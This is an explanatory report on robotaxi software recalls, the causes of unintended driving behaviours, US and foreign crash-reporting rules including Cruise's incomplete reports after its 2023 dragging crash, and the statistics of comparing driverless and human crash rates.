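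Better memory alone would not fix all three. Waymo's software needed to keep the officer in memory, and Zoox's needed to keep the rider in memory. Cruise's software did keep the front of the bus in memory but predicted its movement incorrectly.

### Braking for one danger and causing another

In some recalls, the software's reaction to one danger created another. In June 2022, a Cruise car was turning left across oncoming traffic when its software predicted that an approaching car would turn right into its path. The approaching car was doing about 40 mph in a 25 mph lane for buses and right turns. The Cruise car braked hard to avoid a frontal collision, but the other car went straight on and hit its rear side. Cruise wrote that the software had to choose between two risks and took the one with less potential for a serious collision. It reported that this was the only incident in more than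 123,560 driverless left turns of this kind.

Hard braking can also cause rear-end collisions. NHTSA began investigating Cruise in December 2022 after three reports of such collisions, and Cruise eventually identified eight that might be related. Cruise said the braking could happen because the software wrongly predicted what a vehicle or cyclist close behind would do, because the sensors were less precise at such short range, or because the software reacted wrongly to something ahead. It also said its data showed that its cars braked unexpectedly at a much lower rate than human drivers did. NHTSA still asked for a recall, and Cruise filed one to end the investigation but wrote that it disagreed with the agency's conclusion. A recall therefore doesn't prove that a car was worse than a human driver.

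Zoox had the same kind of problem. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Hard Braking* (2025) describes cars that braked hard when a motorcyclist approached quickly from behind or a cyclist entered a nearby crosswalk. The Robot Report's *Zoox issues voluntary software recall for 258 vehicles* (2025) attributes the recall to two incidents, while NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) reports four in the agency's related investigation.

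Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) gives the most informative account of causes. After one of its cars made a wide right turn and stopped in front of an oncoming lane, Zoox searched its field data and found 62 unnecessary lane crossings near junctions. It gave three causes: mislabelled double-parked vehicles, unexpected changes of route, and "poorly executed attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic". In the last of these, a manoeuvre meant to avoid blocking some drivers put the car in the way of others.

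The table lists these recalls in order of filing. It leaves out the school bus recall and Cruise's dragging recall.

| Recall | Trigger | Who noticed | Stated cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, 22E-072 | Crash during a left turn, June 2022 | Cruise, after the crash | Hard braking after a wrong prediction about a speeding car | No such turns at first, then new software |
| Cruise, 23E-029 | Crash into a bus, March 2023 | Cruise, after the crash | Assumed the hidden front of the bus was still moving | New software two days later |
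| Waymo, 24E-013 | Two cars hit one towed pickup, December 2023 | Waymo, after the crashes | Wrong prediction of the pickup's motion | New software |
| Waymo, 24E-049 | Crash into a utility pole, May 2024 | Waymo, after the crash | Low damage score and missing road edge on the map | New software and map |
| Cruise, 24E-067 | Eight collisions that may involve hard braking, 2021–2023 | NHTSA, from crash reports | Wrong predictions, less precise sensing at close range, wrong reactions to risks ahead | Several software updates |
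| Zoox, 25E-019 | Hard braking and rear-end collisions | NHTSA, from crash reports | None in NHTSA's summary | New software |
| Zoox, 25E-029 | Crash in Las Vegas, April 2025 | Zoox, after the crash | Overconfident prediction about a car in a driveway | No routes above 40 mph at first, then new software |
| Waymo, 25E-034 | At least 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers | NHTSA, though Waymo says it already knew | How the software detected the barriers or responded | New software |
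| Zoox, 25E037 | Car moved off beside a fallen rider, May 2025 | Zoox, after the collision | Person on the ground not detected at very low speed | Fleet paused, then new software |
| Zoox, 25E090 | 62 unnecessary lane crossings, 2025 | Zoox, through field monitoring | Mislabelled vehicles, route changes, poor attempts to keep junctions clear | Two software updates |
| Waymo, 26E026 | Car entered floodwater, April 2026 | Waymo | Slowed but did not stop for detected water | Limits on where and when cars drive; final remedy in development in May 2026 |
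| Waymo, 26E035 | 13 entries into freeway construction zones, April and May 2026 | Waymo | Other hazards ranked too high, or zone not recognised | Freeway limits, then new software |
| Zoox, 26E044 | Car entered a smoky fire scene, June 2026 | Zoox | Heavy smoke not detected or responded to | Kept away from fires, then new software |
| Waymo, 26E086 | 11 entries into closed freeway lanes, October and November 2026 | Not stated | Unusual circumstances | Freeway driving halted; final remedy in development |
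| Waymo, 26E087 | Crash at a junction with police directing traffic, May 2026 | Not stated | Moved off after losing sight of the officer | New software |

### Four kinds of cause

Most of these recalls fall into four groups, though some belong to more than one. Only harms from a missing general fact or a wrong weight are side effects in the narrow sense.

Cases where the software wrongly ranked two legitimate aims fit that sense best. The Bay Area construction zones are a clear example if Waymo's explanation is right, since avoiding other hazards and staying out of closed lanes are both good aims. Zoox's attempts to keep junctions clear, the school bus recall and the Cruise dragging probably belong here too. Cruise also described the left-turn crash as a choice between two risks, but its remedy improved the software's predictions, which suggests that the error was in prediction rather than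 ranking.

In a second group, the software lacked a category of object or situation or misread one, and only a missing category fits the narrow sense. If Waymo's software didn't include the possibility that a towed truck can travel at an angle, it lacked a general fact. The same is true if a car's software doesn't treat an officer's order as still in force once the officer is out of sight. If the software has a category for closure signs but fails to read one, as may have happened in Phoenix, that is ordinary bad driving. The filings seldom give enough detail to tell which happened, and the cases involving gates and chains could be either.

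In the flood and utility pole cases, the car detected the hazard but didn't respond strongly enough. These were side effects in the narrow sense if the software gave the danger too little weight. If it instead misjudged the water's depth or mistook the pole for something soft, the fault was in perception. A higher penalty for deep water or hard objects would then have helped only by making the car overcautious in other situations.

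In the school bus recall, a change to one component disrupted another, because new predictions triggered an older feature meant to keep the car out of the way. Cruise's bus crash may be a second example. The company traced the fault to software released ten weeks earlier, but did not say whether the new code was itself wrong or conflicted with something older. This kind of cause explains how an error got into the software, so it can overlap with any of the other kinds. Whether the result is a side effect in the narrow sense depends on the error.

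Zoox's crash in Las Vegas is hard to classify by cause. Drivers often creep out of a driveway to get a better view and then stop. The crash could have happened because the software lacked this general fact, or because it had the fact but still made an overconfident prediction on that occasion.

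## Which incidents must be reported, and which stay hidden?

A company files a recall only after it decides that its software has a safety defect. Crash reports come sooner. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. The agency noticed the hard braking of Cruise and Zoox cars from these reports. But the order doesn't require a company to report when its driverless car delays an ambulance or passes a stopped school bus without crashing. Even when a company does report a crash, it can ask the agency to withhold the description of what happened.

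### From a street in Santa Monica to a spreadsheet

Waymo's collision with a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026 is a simple case under the order. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines a crash as a physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that causes damage, injury or death, or allegedly does. A company must report a crash on a public road within five calendar days if its automated driving system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the impact and the crash had one of these results:

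- somebody died
- somebody went to hospital for treatment
- a vehicle struck a "vulnerable road user", meaning anyone who isn't in a motor vehicle with at least four wheels
- an airbag deployed
- a vehicle needed towing.

The Waymo car struck a pedestrian, so the company had to report the crash even though the girl got up and walked to the kerb. The five days start when the company receives notice of the crash, whether from the car, a customer, a lawsuit or a news story. It can't wait to verify the facts first. One of Waymo's remote agents called the emergency services, so the company presumably knew that morning and had until 28 January to report. NHTSA opened its investigation on the same day.

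Less serious crashes go into a monthly report, due on the 15th of the following month. These are crashes with more than $1,000 of damage, and those with less damage in which the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

The companies that NHTSA has named and served with the order must report incidents. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) gives their number as 106, including carmakers, software developers and fleet operators. Passengers, pedestrians and car owners don't have to report anything, though anyone can send NHTSA a complaint.

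NHTSA publishes the reported crashes in spreadsheets that it updates every month. According to its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency first removes personal information, the last six digits of the vehicle's identification number and the day of the crash, leaving the month and year. Somebody who had read about the Santa Monica collision could probably find it in the spreadsheet, but matching a spreadsheet entry to a news story would be harder because a large fleet can have many crashes in one month.

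The table applies the current order to invented events, most of which resemble cases from earlier sections. The automated driving system is on in each one.

| Event | Crash report to NHTSA | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A car hits a pedestrian, who walks away | Within five days | It struck a vulnerable road user |
| A car hits a utility pole and needs a tow | Within five days | Tow-away |
| A car scrapes a gate, causing $300 of damage | The following month | No other vehicle was involved |
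| A car brakes for no reason and the driver behind hits it, causing $800 of damage | None | The damage is low and the other vehicle did the striking |
| A car brakes for no reason and its passenger breaks a wrist | None | The car hit nobody and nothing |
| A car passes a stopped school bus | None | No impact |
| A car holds up an ambulance for ten minutes | None | No impact |
| A car drives through a puddle and soaks a pedestrian | None | The car itself did not touch the pedestrian |

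### The 2025 amendment

NHTSA rewrote the order in April 2025, effective 16 June, and lengthened the reporting deadline. The previous version gave companies one day to report crashes that involved a death, a hospital visit or a vulnerable road user, and ten days to update the report. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that companies had to keep staff available at weekends and on holidays to meet the one-day deadline, while the agency often took several days to follow up. Most companies also contacted NHTSA directly after a particularly noteworthy crash. The longer deadline has therefore probably done investigators little harm.

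The new damage threshold matters more for side effects. Companies previously had to report every crash while automated driving was on. They can now leave out a crash if another vehicle ran into theirs, the damage was no more than $1,000, and there was no serious result. NHTSA wanted to filter out cases where somebody bumps into a stationary robotaxi, and says reports of minor "fender benders" seldom help it find defects.

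But the threshold also excludes light collisions in which a moving car brakes for no reason and gets hit from behind. The three rear-end collisions that led NHTSA to investigate Cruise may have been serious enough to report under today's rules. Even so, a fleet with the same fault could cause several light bumps before it caused a bad injury, and the agency would no longer hear about those bumps from the company.

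A change of wording may have opened another gap. The old order covered crashes that "involved" a vulnerable road user, while the new one requires a "strike". In May 2025, an e-scooter rider ran into a stationary Zoox car and fell beside it, which led to a recall. If the same thing happened now and the rider didn't go to hospital, Zoox could argue that no vehicle had struck anybody.

NHTSA asked for comments on the order in March 2026 and received 14. Most supported keeping the order but proposed changes, and in May the agency declined to make any. It said that requiring reports of near misses would add to the burden on companies. It also said that requiring companies to report total mileage would change the order's purpose, which is to give early warning of defects, not to rank companies.

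The current reporting burden is small. NHTSA estimates that each report takes two hours of work, including 20 minutes of a lawyer's time, and that the whole industry spends about $2.4 million a year on labour for reporting. Requiring reports of near misses could multiply that burden, and companies would disagree about what counts as one. These are fair objections to near-miss reports, but they don't apply to every kind of harm that happens without a crash. Waymo counted its cars' stops of two minutes or more during San Francisco's power cut, so companies would have little to dispute in a rule that required them to report long stops in a traffic lane.

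The agency does learn about such harms from other sources, including complaints and news reports. On 8 July 2026 it wrote to developers of driverless cars that it had found "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency crews, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). It found the pattern without mandatory reports, but by then San Francisco's fire department had been documenting the problem for about three years.

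The current order lasts until April 2028. AAMVA, the association of state motor vehicle administrators, calls it the only mechanism of its kind now operating. NHTSA wants to make it a permanent regulation. Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving* reported such a plan when the order was due to expire in April 2026, but as of May 2026 the agency had not published a proposal. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) covers new proposals on tyres and on lights for automated vehicles, but mentions no change to crash reporting.

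### One crash, several reports

NHTSA's spreadsheet can have several rows for one crash, so counting rows doesn't give the number of crashes. Under the old order, if different companies built a car, wrote its driving software and operated it, all three had to report the same crash. Now one report is normally enough, but a second company must still file if it has materially different information. Each update also adds a new version of the report.

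NHTSA gives reports of the same crash a shared identifier so readers can group them. This can fail if a company leaves out the vehicle's identification number or gets it wrong. Companies have also sometimes described driver assistance as automated driving, or the reverse, which puts a crash in the wrong category. The agency says it is working with them to correct this.

The reports also don't include how many vehicles a company operates or how far they drive, so readers can't use them alone to tell which company is safer. A company with 50 crashes may be safer than one with five if its cars drive a hundred times as far.

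Companies must report what they learn about a crash, but they don't have to find out more. If a customer's complaint doesn't mention whether anybody was hurt, the company can file an incomplete report without asking. This matters most for driver assistance, because the carmaker may never hear about a crash in a privately owned car. Robotaxi operators usually have detailed recordings, so gaps in their reports are harder to excuse.

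### Tesla's redacted crashes in Austin

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, on 22 June 2025, six days after the amended order took effect. At first a Tesla employee sat in the passenger seat of each car. The company reported crashes to NHTSA as the order requires, but for months it claimed that its written accounts were confidential, so the public spreadsheet showed a redaction notice in place of each one.

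The order lets a company claim confidentiality for three parts of a report: the version of the driving system, whether the car was within its operating conditions, and the narrative. NHTSA tells companies to keep such claims narrow and to mark the specific words in the narrative that they want to protect. A company must also justify the claim in a separate letter. But the agency withholds the marked text until its chief counsel rules on the claim, so even a broad claim that is eventually rejected keeps the text hidden until then.

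Without the narrative, a reader can still see roughly when the crash happened, what the car hit, what it was doing just before, and how bad the worst injury was. Those fields are enough to count crashes but seldom enough to tell a side effect from a driving failure, because they don't explain why the car did what it did. Waymo's narratives have generally been public, so an operator can evidently describe its crashes without revealing business secrets.

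In at least one of the Austin crashes, a remote operator was driving the car. Tesla had told Senator Markey that its remote staff can drive at up to 10 mph. A crash like this needs a good narrative more than most because readers have to know why the software needed help, what the operator could see on the screen, and whether the connection was slow. Without these details, they may blame the software for the operator's mistake, or treat the crash as ordinary human error when the software had put the car in a difficult situation.

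The 30-second rule also doesn't clearly cover remote driving. An operator must report a crash if the automated driving system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it. If a remote employee had been driving for a minute before the crash, a company could argue that the system was no longer engaged and that it owed no report. NHTSA might well answer that remote driving is part of the system. The agency meant the 30 seconds to cover handovers between a person and the software, and it declined to change the figure in 2026.

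State officials can't see the redacted parts of the reports either. When Texas's transport department and others commented on the reports' publication and accuracy, NHTSA replied that federal law prevents it from giving confidential material to third parties, including state governments. Texas would therefore have to get an account of a crash on its streets from Tesla or the police.

### What Cruise left out

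NHTSA doesn't verify reports before it publishes them. Some commenters wanted independent checks, but the agency said these would slow the reports down and that it already compares the reports with police reports, news stories and complaints. This is reasonable for most crashes. The main example of how it can fail is Cruise's reports on its October 2023 collision in San Francisco.

The morning after its car dragged a woman about 20 feet, Cruise met with several public agencies, including NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). According to a review by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired, roughly a hundred Cruise employees already knew about the dragging. The staff in the meetings did not mention it. They planned to show the dragging by playing the full video, but a poor internet connection interfered with the playback in some meetings. Cruise also continued to give journalists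 an account that ended with the first impact, and it left the dragging out of its first crash reports to NHTSA.

Quinn Emanuel did not find that the evidence established an intent to deceive regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. Cruise had commissioned and paid for this review, so its finding on intent deserves some caution. The penalties did not depend on that finding:

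- California's utilities commission fined Cruise $112,500 in June 2024.
- NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty in September 2024 and required the company to report on its corrective actions.
- In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation. It paid a $500,000 criminal fine under an agreement that deferred prosecution.

The three penalties add up to about $2.1 million. Cruise lost far more when the DMV suspended its permit, and General Motors gave up on the robotaxi business in December 2024.

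The current order still requires complete and truthful reports, with a maximum penalty of about $139 million for a related series of violations. But in a case like Cruise's, the most important fact, that the car started driving again after striking a pedestrian, would belong mainly in the narrative. The checkboxes could accurately record the collision and that she had gone to hospital without including that fact.

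### California's new rules

California collects some of what the federal order leaves out. For years it relied on two kinds of report from companies testing self-driving cars. They had to report collisions within ten days and, once a year, list their "disengagements", the times when a test driver or the software switched off automated driving because of a failure or a safety concern.

Journalists liked to rank companies by miles per disengagement, but this would make a cautious company whose drivers took over early look worse than a reckless one. Disengagements also don't measure the safety of a car with an empty driver's seat, since nobody is there to take over.

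The state replaced this system in 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the new rules on 28 April, with some parts taking effect at once and others later. The rules expand collision reporting, require companies to report the miles their vehicles travel, and add reporting on system failures, hard braking and "immobilizations", when a vehicle gets stuck.

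Instead of disengagements, companies report failures that affect the car's ability to drive. According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, stakeholders wanted this change to avoid large numbers of reports about routine deactivations with no bearing on safety, and the department agreed. The department argues in its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* that the new measure will give it a better view of situations that do affect safety.

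The new measure may suit broken equipment better than side effects. SAE's taxonomy treats a system failure as a malfunction that keeps the system from driving reliably, but a side effect in the narrow sense can happen without a malfunction. If a test driver in California took over because of a flock of gulls or a puddle, that might once have led to a disengagement report. Under the new rules, the company could reasonably say that nothing had failed.

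The figures on hard braking and immobilizations partly make up for this, because they cover what the car did, whatever the reason. Cars stuck at dark traffic lights should appear in them even if every component worked. But the public may not see the details. Waymo confidentially gave the state the time and place of each of its stops during the power cut.

Since 1 July 2026, police who see a driverless car break a traffic law can also put it on record by issuing a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. The company must respond within 72 hours, according to Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog. The DMV can send its own notices requiring information about traffic violations or risky behaviour, and it can restrict a company's fleet size, its cars' speeds, and where and in what weather they drive.

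Police can issue a notice without a collision, so a notice could cover a car that passes a school bus or drives into a closed lane. But an officer has to see it happen, much as Austin's citations mostly depended on the cameras on its school buses.

Other provisions should make it harder for companies to overlook a blocked fire engine. Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, and their cars must leave an area within two minutes if local officials declare it off limits. Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* dates the emergency response provisions to 1 July, three days before Waymo's cars stalled around the San Francisco fireworks.

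Congress or NHTSA could override California's approach. NHTSA wants consistent federal requirements to replace what it calls "an onerous patchwork" of state rules, and it encourages states to match their reporting to its own. A single national form would be easier for companies, but if it replaced California's reports without adding their contents, regulators would lose the best data they are about to get on stuck cars and hard braking. Transport Secretary Sean Duffy has asked Congress for a pilot programme that overrides state laws and for national data sharing, so the result depends on what the shared data would include.

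### Britain, Europe and China

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors who investigate incidents involving authorised self-driving vehicles in order to understand and reduce the risks. Like air accident investigators, they are not tasked with establishing blame or liability. The American NTSB works in a similar way, but it covers every kind of transport and examines only a few road crashes.

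The Act also makes it a crime for companies to give the authorities false safety information or withhold information they require. The offence is more serious if the concealed danger kills or seriously injures somebody. Separate powers let the government act against a company whose vehicle breaks traffic law, whether or not there is a crash. Much of this still depends on detailed regulations, and the government has planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027. Nobody yet knows how readily the inspectors would investigate an incident in which a self-driving car blocked an ambulance.

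The European Union's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, require manufacturers to report on their vehicles after sale. They must report safety-critical events within a month and submit a broader report every year. The rules refer to "occurrences", which can include events that affected safety without causing a crash. The one-month deadline is much longer than NHTSA's five days, but an annual report on near misses could reveal a pattern that individual crash reports don't.

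A draft United Nations global regulation for automated driving takes a similar approach, requiring manufacturers to monitor vehicles in use and report on them. NHTSA has asked the public how the draft should influence the US position and possible domestic rules. If the United States adopted the draft's reporting requirements, companies would have to supply some of the information that NHTSA declined to demand in May 2026.

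China's national rules for road tests and trial services, which three ministries issued in 2021, require a company to inform the local authorities within 24 hours if somebody dies or is seriously injured, or if a vehicle is wrecked. The company must also submit a written analysis after the police have decided who was responsible. The mass stoppage in Wuhan apparently injured nobody, so it did not clearly meet that threshold, though local rules and permits can require more. Baidu would have struggled to hide it anyway, because a hundred cars were standing in the road and passengers were posting videos.

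### Collections that depend on the news

Volunteers and researchers collect many of the cases that official systems miss. Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and its editors decide which reports describe an AI system allegedly causing harm or nearly doing so. Each entry links to public reports, usually news articles. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find and sort news stories about AI incidents. Saisubramanian and colleagues' repository relied on people to submit side effects and collected only seven.

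All of these collections accept incidents without a crash, so they are useful for finding kinds of harm that no regulator has thought to ask about. They are poor for counting incidents, because a robotaxi that stalls in San Francisco may have several reporters nearby, while in a quiet suburb the only witness may be the driver stuck behind it. The editors must also decide whether 20 passes of school buses count as one incident or 20.

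News coverage can miss even a case that the company considers important, such as the first known event involving the school bus defect, which Waymo found in its own data. By contrast, the honking in the parking lot would probably never have appeared in a crash report, a failure report or a police notice, but people complained because it was underneath their bedroom windows.

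## How common are these behaviours, and why does testing miss them?

The rate of a behaviour is the number of cases divided by the amount of driving. News reports seldom give either number, but Waymo's figures allow a rough estimate for the school bus defect. The company linked 12 citations to the defect, and its cars drove about 16 million miles between the first known event and the end of the repair, which works out to one citation per 1.3 million miles. The true rate of illegal passes was higher, since not every pass led to a citation. Cruise estimated that the kind of collision behind its dragging recall was far rarer, occurring once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A test programme has to be very long to find behaviour this rare.

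### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose a harmful behaviour occurs on average once in 5 million miles, and a company drives 1 million test miles before launch. The expected number of cases in testing is 0.2. If every mile carries the same small, independent risk, the number of cases follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability that the test misses the behaviour is e^(−0.2), or about 82 per cent. After launch, a fleet that drives 100 million miles should produce about 20 cases.

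The same formula shows how little a company can conclude from a clean record. If the true rate is *r* cases per mile, the probability of no cases in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5 per cent when *rn* is about 3. A company that has seen no cases in *n* miles can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 3/*n*. After 1 million miles without a case, that limit is three cases per million miles, 15 times the true rate in the example. The company would need to drive about 15 million miles for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour even once.

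In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016), two researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, concluded that self-driving cars would have to drive millions of miles, and possibly billions, to demonstrate that they reliably avoid injuries and deaths. They called for new test methods and adaptable regulations because road testing alone would take too long.

Cases in real fleets are often not independent, which breaks the formula's assumptions and makes testing even less informative. Seven Waymo cars entered Bay Area construction lanes on a single day in May 2026, and two hit the same towed pickup in Phoenix within minutes. If a behaviour averages one case every 5 million miles but cases come in batches of ten, there is an average of one batch every 50 million miles. A test of 15 million miles then has a 74 per cent chance of missing the behaviour, compared with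 5 per cent if the cases were independent.

The formula also assumes that the software stays the same. The miles Waymo's cars drove before August 2025 were no evidence of how they would behave around school buses after that month's update. The count of miles starts again for any behaviour that an update might change. A company can limit the danger by sending an update to a small part of its fleet first, but this mainly catches common faults. If a fleet drives four million miles a week and 5 per cent of its cars have the new software, those cars would take 75 weeks to drive 15 million miles.

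Somebody also has to notice the cases. If people notice only one in ten, the expected number noticed in 100 million miles falls from 20 to two, and there is a 14 per cent chance that nobody notices any.

### What the crash comparisons found

Crashes are easier to notice than splashes or delays, so researchers have measured them best. Awan (2026), in *Waymo research*, reprinted Waymo's summary of its two newest papers, both peer-reviewed and accepted by *Traffic Injury Prevention*. One covers 127 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo's researchers estimated how many injury crashes human drivers would have had in the same places, days of the week and times of day. Waymo's cars had 359 fewer, regardless of fault, and 189 of those would have happened between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m.

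Matching by time is useful because human crash rates after midnight are several times the average, and Waymo does a much larger share of its driving at night than people do. However, the summary gives neither a confidence interval nor the total number of crashes needed to calculate one.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), an earlier journal paper from Waymo, covered 56.7 million miles. Waymo now publishes results on a public page, using the same methods, for 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. The table gives some of them. The counts in the first three rows are calculated from Waymo's percentages, and the intervals are Poisson estimates that treat the human figure as exact.

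| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% (85–97%) |
| Cyclist injured | 9 | 65 | 86% (74–94%) |
| Injury in a front-to-rear crash | 88 | 169 | 48% (36–58%) |

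The main outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS preprint submitted to a journal, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 federal crash records from 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicates, events off public roads and cases where a human was driving, which left 736 crashes. They then judged from the companies' descriptions whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its sides. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved a driverless Waymo car.

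Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent interval from 60 to 75 per cent. The reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix, 71 per cent in Los Angeles and only 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo had two such crashes, too few for a comparison.

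The study also includes too few crashes to give precise estimates for particular groups of victims. For cyclists, there were three crashes and the rate was 1.19 times the human rate, but the interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69, so the true rate could be far lower than the human rate or more than three times as high. The study isn't fully independent of Waymo either. The company supplied the mileage, and Teoh and Kidd had earlier written a checklist for such comparisons with Waymo staff.

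It is even harder to show a difference in fatal crash rates. The human drivers in the study were involved in a fatal crash about once in 45 million miles. Waymo's cars were involved in none, but a fleet with the same fatal crash rate as those drivers would have a one-in-three chance of having none over 50 million miles. It would take about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show a lower rate than the human drivers' with 95 per cent confidence. Waymo has since driven further than that, but it says it still doesn't have enough miles for a statistical test of deaths.

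### Which human drivers, on which streets?

In both comparisons, Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers, but the crash rates used for human drivers differ widely. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27.

Part of the difference comes from under-reporting. The police never hear about roughly 32 per cent of injury crashes, according to a national estimate, so Waymo multiplies its human benchmark by about 1.5. This adjustment leaves most of the gap unexplained. Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense areas with more crashes. The IIHS figure covers a wider region that includes Oakland.

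Waymo's adjustment for location is sensible, since a car that works in a city centre should not be judged against driving in quiet suburbs. But the adjustment makes the result depend heavily on a model. A stricter test compares Waymo's injury rate in San Francisco, 0.67 per million miles, with the lower IIHS benchmark. Waymo's rate is still 47 per cent below that benchmark, even though its count includes minor injuries that human drivers might never have reported.

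The IIHS method has a different weakness, because it relies on the companies' own accounts. In the single-author preprint *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to classify such accounts. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the self-driving car had struck the other party, but the model identified only seven of these from the text. Human readers may do better, but they can't recover facts that a company left out.

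The IIHS figures show signs of this problem. Police were involved in 16 per cent of the crashes that the researchers judged not worth reporting, 42 per cent of the "maybe" cases and 68 per cent of the "yes" cases. That amounts to about 179 crashes with police involvement, slightly more than the 159 in the analysis, though police may take an interest in a minor bump because it involves a robotaxi. If Waymo's count were too low by the same proportion, the ratio would rise from 0.32 to about 0.36, which is still a large reduction.

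Empty cars lower the injury figures in particular, because they have no occupants to hurt. Nearly half of the 64 Waymo crashes involved an empty car. In Jang's data, which covers several companies, somebody was injured in 28 per cent of the more serious driverless crashes, compared with 66 per cent of human-driven ones. When Jang counted only occupied cars, the driverless figure rose to 44 per cent, so empty cars accounted for about 42 per cent of the gap. Waymo answers that its airbags deploy whether or not anybody is inside, and that its reduction in crashes that set off an airbag is about as large as its reduction in injuries.

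Driving empty puts fewer people at risk, which is a benefit unless the empty trips add traffic. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) cites a report that Waymo's cars spend nearly 15 per cent more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft cars do. A rate per mile can't measure the harm caused by driving extra miles.

Both comparisons leave out freeways, where Waymo drove little or not at all during the periods they cover, so they provide no evidence about the cars that entered freeway construction zones in 2026. They also compare Waymo with the average human driver, whose record includes drunk and distracted driving. Teoh and colleagues point out that beating this average doesn't make a fleet "safe". To compare its crash rate with that of sober, attentive drivers, Waymo would need to know how many miles people drive in that state, and nobody has reliable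 figures.

### Other companies' fleets

Waymo's results don't apply to other companies. Of the 159 crashes in the IIHS analysis, 50 involved Cruise, ten involved Zoox and ten involved other companies. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that these companies don't publish the mileage needed to calculate crash rates.

Because mileage data are missing, Jang compares the mix of crash types. When two human drivers are in a rear-end crash, one strikes and the other is struck, so the ratio of striking to struck vehicles is 1. For driverless cars in the more serious rear-end crashes, the ratio was 0.12, so they were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit another vehicle. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path also made up a much smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes.

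This method can't show whether a fleet crashes often. A car that brakes needlessly and gets hit from behind would also have a low ratio, and Cruise and Zoox both recalled software for hard braking. Jang found that the self-driving cars weren't unusually likely to be stationary when hit from behind. But a car that is braking hard is still moving, so this finding doesn't rule out needless braking.

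The mix of crashes mostly reflects Waymo's, which made up 79 per cent of the driverless crashes in the comparison. Without Waymo, the rear-end ratio was 0.14, but its interval ran from 0 to 0.45. Researchers can also exclude the other companies by accident, because companies fill in the federal form's field for operator type differently. Waymo enters "None", while Cruise entered a remote operator. A search for driverless crashes that accepts only "None" finds 455 from Waymo and one from all other companies combined.

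### Rates per mile and rates per encounter

A fleet can have a low crash rate and still have a serious new side effect. Streetsblog notes that the IIHS study covers only collisions, so it leaves out cars that pass school buses, block emergency vehicles or park in bike lanes. Even when a side effect causes crashes, an average over all driving can hide it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a self-driving car comes upon a stopped school bus once in 10,000 miles, illegally passes one bus in 50, and injures a child in one pass out of 1,000. The fleet then passes a bus once in 500,000 miles and injures a child once in 500 million. This would raise Waymo's overall rate from 0.67 to 0.672 injury crashes per million miles, a change far too small for any of these studies to detect. But a fleet that drives four million miles a week would illegally pass eight buses a week, and parents at the bus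 stop would see it happen.

The useful figure is the rate of illegal passes per encounter with a stopped bus. By the same rule as before, a company needs about 3,000 encounters without a violation to show that its cars illegally pass fewer than one stopped bus in 1,000. In the invented example, the cars would have to drive 30 million miles to have that many encounters.

Waymo is best placed to count its cars' encounters with school buses, because the cars record what they detect. But if the software doesn't recognise a bus, it may record no encounter, and the worst failures would then be missing from both the count of failures and the count of encounters. A school district could check Waymo's count by comparing the positions of its buses with those of Waymo's cars.

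Other behaviours need other denominators, and some are harder to obtain.

| Behaviour | Encounters to count | Who could count them |
|---|---|---|
| Passing a school bus | Stopped buses that the car had to wait for | The company, with a check from the school district |
| Blocking an emergency crew | Emergency vehicles and scenes near the car | The company and the city's dispatchers, each in part |
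| Entering a closed lane | Closures on the car's route | The company, with closure times from the road agency |
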